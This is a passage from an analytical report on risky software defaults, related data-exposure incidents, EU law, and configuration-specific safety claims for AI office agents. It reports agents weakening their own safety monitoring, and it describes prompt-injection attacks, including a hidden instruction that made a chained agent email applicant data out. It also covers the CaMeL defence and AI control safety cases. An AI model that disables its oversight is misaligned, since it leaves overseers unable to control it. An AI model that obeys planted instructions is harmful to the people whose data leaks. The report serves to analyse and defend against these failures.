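Open defaults also help people work together. In a design studio where all 20 people work on every project, a closed default makes them ask for access to files they are all supposed to use. A hospital with 5,000 staff needs a closed default, and both may buy the same product.

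A strict default can cause more exposure than a loose one. When the narrow link to Priya's salary spreadsheet didn't work for a manager, her colleague opened access to the whole site instead.

### Why critics blame the default

UpGuard accepts that customers configured the exposed websites it found. It argues that when so many customers make the same mistake, the vendor should change the product instead of calling each case a user error. A warning in the documentation had not prevented the mistakes, and several public bodies told UpGuard that their own security reviews had missed the problem.

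Customers may also lack the information to correct a mistake. The State of Indiana had to get access logs from Microsoft to find out whether anyone besides UpGuard had taken its data.

Vendors and UpGuard both have commercial interests. A vendor avoids blame if the customer is at fault, and easy sharing makes its product more attractive. UpGuard sells software for monitoring such risks.

They mostly agree about what the software did but disagree about whether leaving a setting alone counts as choosing it. Whether it does depends partly on how often people change a default when they would prefer a different setting.

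### How strongly defaults persist

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default had an average effect of *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Under a standard conversion, if 30% of people pick an option when they have to opt in, about 60% would end up with it when they have to opt out.

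The effect varied a lot across studies. Several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the normal state of affairs. People seem likely to see a setting that a large software company has already filled in as one or the other.

The average is probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily. Maier and colleagues (2022) found strong signs of this publication bias in research on nudges, a wider group of techniques that includes defaults. The studies behind the average also dealt mainly with choices such as consumer purchases, and an administrator whose job is to review settings may behave differently.

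Evidence from Microsoft's business customers suggests that companies keep safe defaults as well as risky ones. Microsoft gives new tenants a package of login protections, including multifactor authentication, which it calls security defaults. In 2022 it reported that most tenants left the package on, and that they had 80% less account compromise than its customers overall. Newer tenants may differ from older ones in other ways, so the package may not account for the whole difference.

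### Four vendors that changed a default

| Change | Did it cover existing customers? | Did anyone measure exposure afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Power Apps, 2021: lists of records obey the permissions on their tables | Yes for data feeds; at first only new sites for other lists and forms | UpGuard saw some sites close, but published no repeat count |
| Salesforce, 2020–21: guests can read records only through special sharing rules | Yes, and customers can't turn it off | No published count |
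| Amazon S3, 2023: new storage blocks public access | No | Yes, but without a clear figure from before the change |
| Supabase, 2026: new database tables stay closed until a developer opens them | Yes for new tables; existing tables stay as they were | Too recent |

Companies used Power Apps portals to build public websites with little programming. A portal could show a list of records from a table, and the developer could turn on a data feed so that other programs could read the list. The list ignored any permissions set on the table unless the developer also turned on a separate setting, which was off by default. If the setting stayed off, anyone who knew the site's address could find the feed and read the records without logging in.

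In 2021 UpGuard found more than a thousand lists open in this way, across a few hundred portals. It notified 47 organizations that had exposed personal information, including American Airlines, the Maryland Department of Health and New York City's schools. The portals held 38 million records in total, but some people appeared in more than one. Indiana's two main lists, for example, had about 1.09 million records describing roughly 750,000 people.

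After five days, Microsoft decided the behavior was "by design" and closed UpGuard's report. But Microsoft's own staff had made the same mistake, exposing 332,000 records of people on its global payroll through one of its portals. Since they overlooked a warning their own company had written, ordinary customers could hardly be expected to do better.

Microsoft said in its defense that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way and that its main design tool already had strong privacy settings (Jercich, *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*). A few hundred portals may have been a small share of the total. But the defense also shows that the risk depended on which of Microsoft's tools a developer happened to use.

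Microsoft then changed the default so that every new website enforced table permissions on all lists and forms, regardless of the separate setting. It also required these permissions for data feeds on both new and existing websites, which closed the route UpGuard had found. From October 2022, new sites were also private until somebody chose to publish them. The consultancy MTCCRM reported in *Preparing for Microsoft's Legacy Portal Deprecations* that Microsoft planned to extend enforcement to all lists and forms on older sites in June 2026, nearly five years after UpGuard's findings.

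Exposures continued after the change. In September 2024, researchers at AppOmni found more than a million staff records from Britain's National Health Service on a site built with Power Pages, the product's new name. Permissions on some tables gave access to visitors who hadn't logged in (Jackson, 2024, *1.1 Million UK NHS Employee Records Exposed From Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration*). In August 2026, an extortion group called ExfilSquad published 27 million records from 13 organizations. The security company Fortra considers badly configured Power Pages sites the most likely source (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Confirm ExfilSquad's Access to Sensitive Data Across 13 Organizations*).

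These later cases support the vendors more than the earlier ones did. Microsoft's *Configuring table permissions* explains that Power Pages now restricts access to records until somebody grants it, so a person had to give anonymous visitors permission. A safer default can't stop someone from deliberately opening a table to the public and misjudging what is in it.

These cases don't show whether exposure rose or fell. FINRA warned brokerage firms of more than 10,000 "potentially vulnerable" Power Pages sites, but Fortra describes a similar number only as publicly reachable. Being reachable is normal for a public website and doesn't indicate what its permissions are.

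Salesforce went further than Microsoft by changing guest access for every customer with a public site. Guests start with no access to any record, and an administrator can add exceptions only through sharing rules. In early 2021 Salesforce also removed guests' permission to edit or delete records.

This could disrupt customers' sites. In its *Guest User Security Policy Resource Center*, Salesforce warned that a "Public Site outage is possible if no action is taken". Guests could lose the ability to upload files or complete some forms. Salesforce offered a report listing what guests could access, so that customers could test the effects beforehand.

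Salesforce now describes its defaults as "the most restrictive they can be for guest users". This looks right for records, but other gaps remain. Salesforce did not remove guests from public groups they had already joined, so customers had to do it themselves. Salesforce also advises customers to turn on a filter because guests might otherwise see the profiles of internal users. The 2026 thefts from Salesforce sites, five years after the change, happened because customers had granted guests too much access.

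Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, according to Amazon's cloud division (AWS, 2022). The 2023 change added a second barrier that stops someone from making a private bucket public by mistake. A developer who wants a public bucket has to remove this barrier first.

Amazon had applied this protection since 2018 to buckets that people created by hand in its web console. According to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), the new default also covered buckets created by software but did not change existing buckets. AWS (2023) announced in late April that the change had reached all its regions.

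After the default changed, Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that 1.48% of buckets were effectively public in 2024, compared with 1.5% in 2023. Over the same year, the share of buckets with the barrier to public access rose from 73% to 79%, which Datadog attributes partly to the new default.

These numbers aren't enough to conclude that the default achieved nothing. The 2023 figure may come from after the change. The change left old buckets as they were, and many public buckets are meant to be public, such as those that hold a website's images. If a fifth of the buckets in the later count were new and none of them was public, the public share should have fallen to about 1.2%. It didn't, so either there were fewer new buckets or developers kept making some of them public.

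Supabase, which hosts databases for app developers, has compromised by changing its default only for new tables. Until this year, a new table in the standard part of a database was reachable over the internet as soon as it existed, although separate rules could still hide its rows. Supabase ended this automatic access for new projects from May 30 and scheduled the same change to new tables in existing projects for October 30, according to Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026). Existing tables keep their access, so running apps don't break, but tables exposed by mistake stay exposed.

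AI coding tools that assume a new table is reachable need updating. Otherwise the tables they create won't work until someone grants access, which is annoying but far safer than leaving new tables open until someone restricts them.

### Defaults that vendors documented and kept

Other vendors explain a risky default and leave it in place. ServiceNow, for instance, clarified its documentation in response to AppOmni's findings about agents discovering one another.

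Azure App Service, Microsoft's service for hosting web apps, has a setting called "Require authentication". When a team turns it on for an internal dashboard, every account in the tenant can sign in, including those of contractors and guests, as KBY Technologies' *Turning On App Service Authentication With Microsoft Entra* explains. Microsoft documents this, but the team might still think it has restricted the dashboard to its own members. If the app were a chat page for an agent with its own service account, anyone in the tenant could use that account's access.

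Power Pages also kept a loose default. CyberScoop reported in 2024 that the product's site-level settings made it easy for people to register and access data they shouldn't. Aaron Costello of AppOmni nevertheless put the responsibility on customers, telling CyberScoop that they needed to pay more attention to the security settings.

Documenting a default is enough when the person who sets up the software reads the documentation and understands the risk. The payroll portal suggests that this is too much to expect, even inside Microsoft. An employee who builds an agent in an afternoon is even less likely to do so.

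### What the law requires

Three EU laws bear on defaults, and each puts the duty on a different party.

Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data, to process by default only the data it needs for each purpose. The rule also covers who can access the data. In particular, the controller must not by default make personal data accessible to "an indefinite number of natural persons" unless the individual concerned intervenes.

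A public internet feed of patients' names is close to what the last part describes. Priya's spreadsheet is less clear, since 3,000 employees are a large but definite number. Her employer would still have a problem under the general rule, because a warehouse supervisor doesn't need his colleagues' salaries to do his job.

The controller is normally the customer. A vendor that hosts the data on the customer's behalf is usually a processor, and Article 25 doesn't bind processors directly. The law's preamble says only that regulators and others should encourage software producers to take data protection into account. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a controller that uses off-the-shelf software should assess its risks and switch off functions that have no legal basis. A European company therefore can't defend an open setting by saying the vendor shipped it that way.

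The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell products with a "secure by default configuration", unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, but the duty on defaults applies only from December 11, 2027. Products on the market before then are exempt from this duty unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

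The act covers software and connected devices, but it covers a manufacturer's online service only if a product needs that service to perform one of its functions. The act may therefore cover the cloud service behind an installed phone app, but it generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only through a browser. The EU's NIS2 Directive sets security duties for cloud providers but has no comparable rule about default settings. Much of the software in which office agents run may therefore fall outside the only law that directly regulates vendors' defaults. Microsoft 365 is hard to classify because it combines installed programs with online services.

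The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, design the system so that people can oversee it, and supply instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs. The act doesn't specify which files an agent may open by default.

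An agent that drafts emails is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants or evaluates employees can be. A company that turns a general office agent into a tool for ranking staff may also become a provider without meaning to, and take on a provider's duties.

The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date its high-risk duties would start to apply to uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Companies that use agents for such purposes should confirm the date in force before planning around it.

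### Which party can fix which default at least cost

Suppose a share *q* of customers want a setting open, and opening it costs each of them *k*. The rest want it closed, but a share *u* of those would never notice that it was open, and each of them would then face an expected loss of *h*. A closed default is cheaper overall if

*q* × *k* < (1 − *q*) × *u* × *h*

As an invented example, suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers with public websites, and 300 of them want anonymous visitors to read some data. If the setting is closed by default, opening it costs each of the 300 about $100, or $30,000 in total. If it is open by default, 10% of the other 700 might not notice. If each of those 70 had a 5% chance of a $200,000 loss, the expected cost would be $700,000, so the vendor should close the setting by default.

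The answer can be different for file sharing inside a company, because a closed default would require staff to grant access to files again and again. If that cost each of the 300 companies $10,000 a year, the closed default would cost them $3 million a year in total. In that case, the vendor could let each company choose the default when it sets up its tenant.

Agents raise *h* because they find files that employees never would have found. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) similarly argues that autonomous agents turn familiar misconfigurations in cloud services into exposure faster. A default that was sensible when only people searched may therefore need to change even if customers' preferences haven't changed.

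| Setting | Who can fix it most cheaply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether strangers can read data on a new website | The vendor | Most customers want it closed, and the others open it once |
| Open settings at existing customers | The vendor, with each customer's help | The vendor can list them, but only the customer knows which ones it needs |
| The default link for sharing files | The company's administrator | It depends on how the company works |
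| Who can open a particular file | The owner of the site | Nobody else knows who needs it |
| Whose permissions a new agent uses | The vendor for the starting value; the administrator for exceptions | Makers rarely see what they are giving away |
| Which agents can call one another | The vendor for the starting value; the maker for each connection | Otherwise connections form without anyone deciding |

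The second row is the hardest in practice. A vendor that changes everyone's settings at once may cause new exposures. MTCCRM warns that when lists suddenly go blank, someone may grant access to every record to get the site working again. Salesforce gives customers a report and a deadline, so they have time to grant access more carefully.

Administrators can also act on their own if the vendor gives them a tenant-wide control. Microsoft's *Governance setting to control anonymous access to Dataverse data in Power Pages* describes one that turns off anonymous access to data and keeps makers from granting it again. SharePoint's hero links still lack a tenant-wide control, and only Microsoft can add one.

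## Writing a safety claim that states its configuration

A safety claim is a statement, with evidence, that an agent will not cause more than a stated harm under stated conditions. The agent's vendor and the company that buys it have to work together to write a good one, because the vendor has run far more tests on the model, but only the customer can see how its tenant is set up.

### Claims about behavior and claims about harm

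"The agent disclosed restricted material in 2% of 1,000 test tasks" is a claim about the agent's behavior in one test, which somebody else can repeat to check the result. If a company says "The agent will not expose our customers' data", it is making a claim about harm, and whether that is true depends on what the agent can read at that company and who sees its output.

A developer can make the behavior claim without knowing anything about its customers, but the claim has to describe the test, because every benchmark has its own configuration. Harm also depends on how many people see each disclosure, so the 2% alone doesn't measure it.

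### Why claims about harm depend on configuration

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay about misuse, that most questions about AI safety make no sense until someone specifies the context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people a link to a harmful web page. They write that "phishing emails are just regular emails", because the harm is in the web page, which the model never sees. A model therefore can't be made to refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write emails at all.

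Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies to accidents and prompt injection, "though less strongly", but they don't work out how. An office agent can often see part of the context, such as a recipient's address or a "Confidential" label, so it is better placed to avoid harm than a model that only drafts text. For agent failures, the argument needs its own premises:

1. The harm a failure does depends on what the agent can reach, who sees the result and how long it takes someone to stop it.
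2. Customers control much of this, and they make different choices.
3. Customers can change their choices after the developer has finished testing.
4. A claim that names no configuration covers all of them.
5. Therefore, a developer who claims that harm will stay below some level, without naming a configuration, needs evidence that it will stay below that level at every customer.

If *H*(*m*, *c*) is the expected harm from model *m* under configuration *c*, the developer has to show that

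*H*(*m*, *c*) ≤ *h* for every *c*

where *h* is the harm it has promised not to exceed.

Premise 1 has exceptions. If an agent gives an employee dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products, file permissions don't affect the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar exception for content that is harmful no matter how it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

A vendor is most likely to dispute premise 4. It could argue that a "safe" agent, like a "safe" ladder, is understood to be safe in normal use. But people broadly agree on how to use a ladder, whereas two universities that use SharePoint can have different default links. A vendor who means "safe with the settings we ship" can list those settings so that the claim names a configuration.

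Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Cullen is right about where to make improvements, since a model that leaks less is better for every customer. But that doesn't mean the developer can predict how much harm the remaining leaks will do.

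The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* makes the opposite case. It argues that an app that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog" is safe however intelligent its model is. That is true as long as nothing important depends on the answer. If a factory used the app to decide which packages get an allergy warning, a wrong answer could put someone in the hospital.

A developer could still avoid describing each customer's settings by showing that the model cannot do the harm, by showing that the harm is acceptable even under the worst settings, or by building limits into the product.

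### When the model is unable to do the harm

A model that can't find flaws in software can't use new ones to break into a customer's systems, whatever permissions the customer has given it. A developer with good evidence that its model can't find flaws would not need to see anyone's settings to make this claim.

However, the argument works only for harms that take unusual skill. To leak a salary, an agent only has to read a file and copy a number into a message, and an agent that couldn't do this would be useless for office work.

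Even for harms that are difficult to carry out, a model's ability depends partly on its tools. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A test with poor tools might have missed this ability. A developer who claims that a model lacks an ability therefore has to test the model with the best tools a customer could provide, and test again when better ones appear.

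An agent without an email tool can't send email, but that limit comes from its configuration and disappears when somebody adds the tool.

### When the claim holds under the worst settings

A developer could instead assume the widest access and the largest audience, and show that the expected harm is still acceptable.

This is practically impossible for most office agents. Suppose the worst failure at any customer would cost $100 million, and the developer wants to promise an expected cost of at most $10,000 a year at a firm that runs 2.5 million tasks a year. If any failure could be the worst one, the agent may fail only once in 25 billion tasks. Confirming that rate would take about 75 billion tasks without a failure, or 30,000 years of the firm's work.

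It is unclear which settings are the worst, because customers can connect an agent to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it, and very narrow access can also cause mistakes.

A worst-case figure can also be nearly useless to customers with safer settings. VentureBeat reports prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that used the model only for restricted coding would have learned very little from the 78.6% figure.

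### When the agent carries its own limits

Built-in limits are more promising because they can hold in every tenant. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") is the best-known design of this kind against prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced it in 2025.

An ordinary agent reads an email and then decides what to do next, so text in the email can influence the decision. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL separates the two:

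1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails, files or web pages.
2. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and when.
3. Other software runs the program and stores whatever the tools return, without showing it to the planning model.
4. If the task involves understanding that content, for example to summarize it, a second model reads it. The second model has no tools that can take sensitive actions.
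5. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each use of a tool, it checks this record against a security policy.

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the payroll. The planning model has written a program that reads one email and summarizes it. The hidden text may spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the payroll. If the task did involve sending mail, the policy could still stop confidential data from going to an outside address.

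This supports a claim that a benchmark alone could not, because the design itself prevents outside text from adding new actions to the plan.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful, since the planning model has to write its program before the tools return any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. Using CaMeL for each agent lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss may therefore shrink as models improve.

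That test used no security policies, which can lower task completion much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks. CaMeL completed 67% of runs with one model and 71% with another when policy checks were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, while a few attacks succeeded without them.

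The banking tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in ordinary agent work. On the full benchmark, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. Both comparisons come from researchers with a rival design, and CaMeL might do better with more careful setup. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate on the same benchmark.

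CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, now an old model, the median task took 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text with CaMeL as with no defense.

### Who writes CaMeL's policy

Somebody has to write these rules, and the rules can be wrong. Tallam and Miller point out that each tool needs its own policy, so a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies.

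The right policy also varies between users, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems. In the survey's example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines would get in the way of someone who books through a specialist travel service, and would be too loose for someone who never wants to share the details. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests partly because the results would have depended on which ones they picked. The policy is part of the configuration, so a safety claim based on CaMeL has to state it.

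CaMeL checks its policy each time the agent uses a tool, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to express requirements for a whole run. One such requirement would be that every customer who complains must eventually get a reply.

Connecting agents can break the guarantee altogether. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database that said to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The main agent copied the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

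The researchers fixed this by making agents pass outside data separately from instructions. In a larger test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and never with the fix. An administrator who lets one CaMeL agent call another may therefore void the original guarantee without changing either agent.

CaMeL doesn't prevent every failure either. It trusts the user's request, so if a user tells the agent to pay whatever a file asks for, a forged file can redirect the money. The planning model could also write a harmful plan, by mistake or in pursuit of its own aims, and only the policy could block it. The software that enforces the limits can also have faults. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer text.

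Built-in limits are still the best of the three options for an office agent. They work by fixing part of the configuration in advance, so the safety claim has to specify which part the product fixes and which part the customer sets.

### Agents that change their own settings

A safety claim based on settings assumes that they stay the same while the agent works, and the strongest objection is that the agent may change them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission.

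How much this matters depends on how often it happens and what the agent could do afterward. Let *b* be the chance that an agent gets around its limits in a given year. The expected harm is then

(1 − *b*) × *H*<sub>inside</sub> + *b* × *H*<sub>outside</sub>

where *H*<sub>inside</sub> is the yearly harm if the limits hold and *H*<sub>outside</sub> is the yearly harm if they don't. In the earlier cost example, tight settings led to an expected cost of $12,500 a year and loose ones to $350,000. If there is a 1% chance that the agent turns the tight settings into the loose ones, the expected cost rises to about $15,900, so tightening them is still well worth it.

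But an agent that can remove its limits might do far more damage than the loose settings would have allowed. If *H*<sub>outside</sub> were $20 million, the same 1% would raise the expected cost to about $212,000, and nearly all of it would come from the unlikely case.

A company can lower *b* by preventing the agent's account from editing its own permissions, approval rules or logs, and by running monitoring on a system the agent can't change. This works against an agent that would use whatever permissions it has, but it protects less well against one that can find and exploit security flaws. The company therefore also needs evidence about whether the model tries to get around limits and how often it succeeds. The developer will usually have to supply that evidence, because such attempts may be too rare for one customer to measure.

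A safety claim therefore needs separate evidence for the model's behavior and for its configuration. A careful model with very wide access can still do great damage when it fails, and a model that tampers with its settings may loosen tight restrictions.

### How car makers divide the evidence

The car industry has a method for combining safety evidence from a supplier and an integrator, the company that builds the supplier's part into a car. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part, called a "safety element out of context", without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and shows that the part meets its safety requirements if those assumptions are true. The integrator has to verify them for its car. If one is false, somebody has to change the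 part or the car, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

Suppose a supplier designs an electronic parking brake for cars of up to 1,800 kilograms. It can test the brake thoroughly without knowing who will buy it. A manufacturer that wants to fit the brake to a 2,400-kilogram van can't rely on those tests, even though nothing is wrong with the brake.

An agent's vendor could state its assumptions in the same way, and the customer could verify them before giving staff access.

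| The vendor's assumption | How the customer can verify it |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the permissions of the person asking | Ask it about a file that only its maker can open |
| Staff can't open restricted files they don't need | Review all-staff grants, then test with marked documents |
| Only the person asking sees the answer | List every place the agent can post or send to |
| The agent can't change its own permissions or monitoring | Check its account's roles, then try to make it change a setting in a test tenant |
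| Somebody can stop the agent within 15 minutes | Run a drill and time it |

ISO 26262 doesn't cover office software, so customers would have to ask for such a list. They would also have to verify it more than once, because staff share new files every day and a vendor can replace the model overnight, whereas a van's weight changes little after it leaves the factory.

### What system cards and safety cases cover

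Recent system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, show that a model's behavior depends on its setup as well as its training. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, had improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A system prompt is the standing text that a service gives a model before the user's first message. In June, Anthropic had said that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with some child-safety problems that it was still working to fix in training. A company that builds its own agent on one of these models normally writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume the same results.

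Developers also separate some results by product or type of work. Anthropic reports prompt-injection tests separately for coding, computer use and browser use. OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", its line of always-on agents, to the GPT-6 Astra card when it introduced them. Other results compare models. For example, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. This comparison can help a customer choose a model, but it doesn't limit the harm either model could do.

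These results concern settings that the developer chose or tested. They don't describe a customer's file permissions or who reads the channel where the customer's agent posts, and a developer could hardly test every combination.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. A long-standing definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence requires it to show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Published examples for AI vary in how much they depend on the environment. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks, and if that argument succeeds, customers' settings hardly matter.

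*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) outlines an argument that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company would not smuggle out sensitive data. The argument requires the safeguards to work at least as well in real use as they did in testing, so a company with different safeguards would need to test its own. This argument is closer to what a customer needs than the previous example, but neither is a safety case for a product a company can buy.

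### A sample claim for a document assistant

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, recommends that before testing an agent, a company define the agent's permitted and prohibited tasks, its data and tools, its users, its owner and the systems it depends on. A safety claim needs most of this information, plus a limit on the harm and a list of changes that void the claim.

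Suppose Priya's company wants to give its 3,000 employees an assistant that answers questions about company policies and projects. The table compares a bad safety claim about this assistant with a better one, using invented details for both.

| | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Our assistant is safe for business use." | From January 4 to April 2, 2027, we expect at most 20 exposures. No single answer will expose restricted content to more than one employee. |
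| Model version | "The latest AI" | Version 4.2, with the system prompt saved on December 1 and automatic updates off |
| Identity used | "Respects your permissions" | The person asking, for every tool |
| Maximum reach | "All your company's knowledge" | Files on 40 approved sites, if the person asking can open them. The assistant can't change files, send mail, use the web or call other agents. |
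| Audience | Not stated | Only the person asking |
| Tests | "99% safe in testing" | Reviewers found no restricted content in 3,000 randomly chosen answers from a pilot. The assistant found none of the marked documents outside the approved sites. In 200 attempts, testers never got it to change its own settings. |
| Evidence | "Meets leading standards" | The permissions report of December 14, the roles of every account involved, the test logs, and the names of the reviewers |
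| Changes that void it | None | A new model version or system prompt; a new tool, site or connected agent; a different identity; a new all-staff grant on an approved site; a failed weekly test |

The limit of 20 comes from the review of answers. With no failures in 3,000 answers, the true rate is probably at most 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the 20,000 questions the company expects during the period would produce at most 20 failures. Each answer goes to one person. The claim doesn't cover what employees do with an answer after they receive it.

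The limit of one employee per answer comes from the configuration. If the model failed ten times as often as the company thought, there could be 200 exposures, but each answer would still cause at most one. If someone let the assistant post to an all-staff channel, a single failure could cause 3,000 exposures.

The bad version of the claim sounds reassuring, but it can be true of a system that still causes harm. If 1% of answers are unsafe, 20,000 questions produce 200 unsafe answers. Similarly, Copilot was respecting permissions when it showed Tom his colleagues' salaries.

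Even after 200 failed attempts to make the assistant change its settings, up to about 1.5% of such attempts could still succeed, so the list of account roles matters more here. If neither the assistant nor the person asking has a role that can change those settings, the assistant would have to get around the access controls to change them. An administrator does have such a role, so the company should have her use the assistant from an ordinary account when she asks it questions.

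The vendor can supply the model version, its behavior test results and a list of its assumptions, but only the company can supply the permissions report and the review of its own answers. The company also has to notice when something in the last row happens, for example by running a nightly script that compares the current settings with the saved ones.

The tests a company needs depend on what changed. If the vendor replaces the model in February, the permissions report is still useful, but reviewers need to check a new sample of answers, and testers need to try again to make the assistant change its settings. If an administrator adds the finance site, the model is the same, but the pilot never included finance files. The company needs a new permissions report, new marked documents and a new sample of answers, and it can keep the assistant off the finance site until they are ready.
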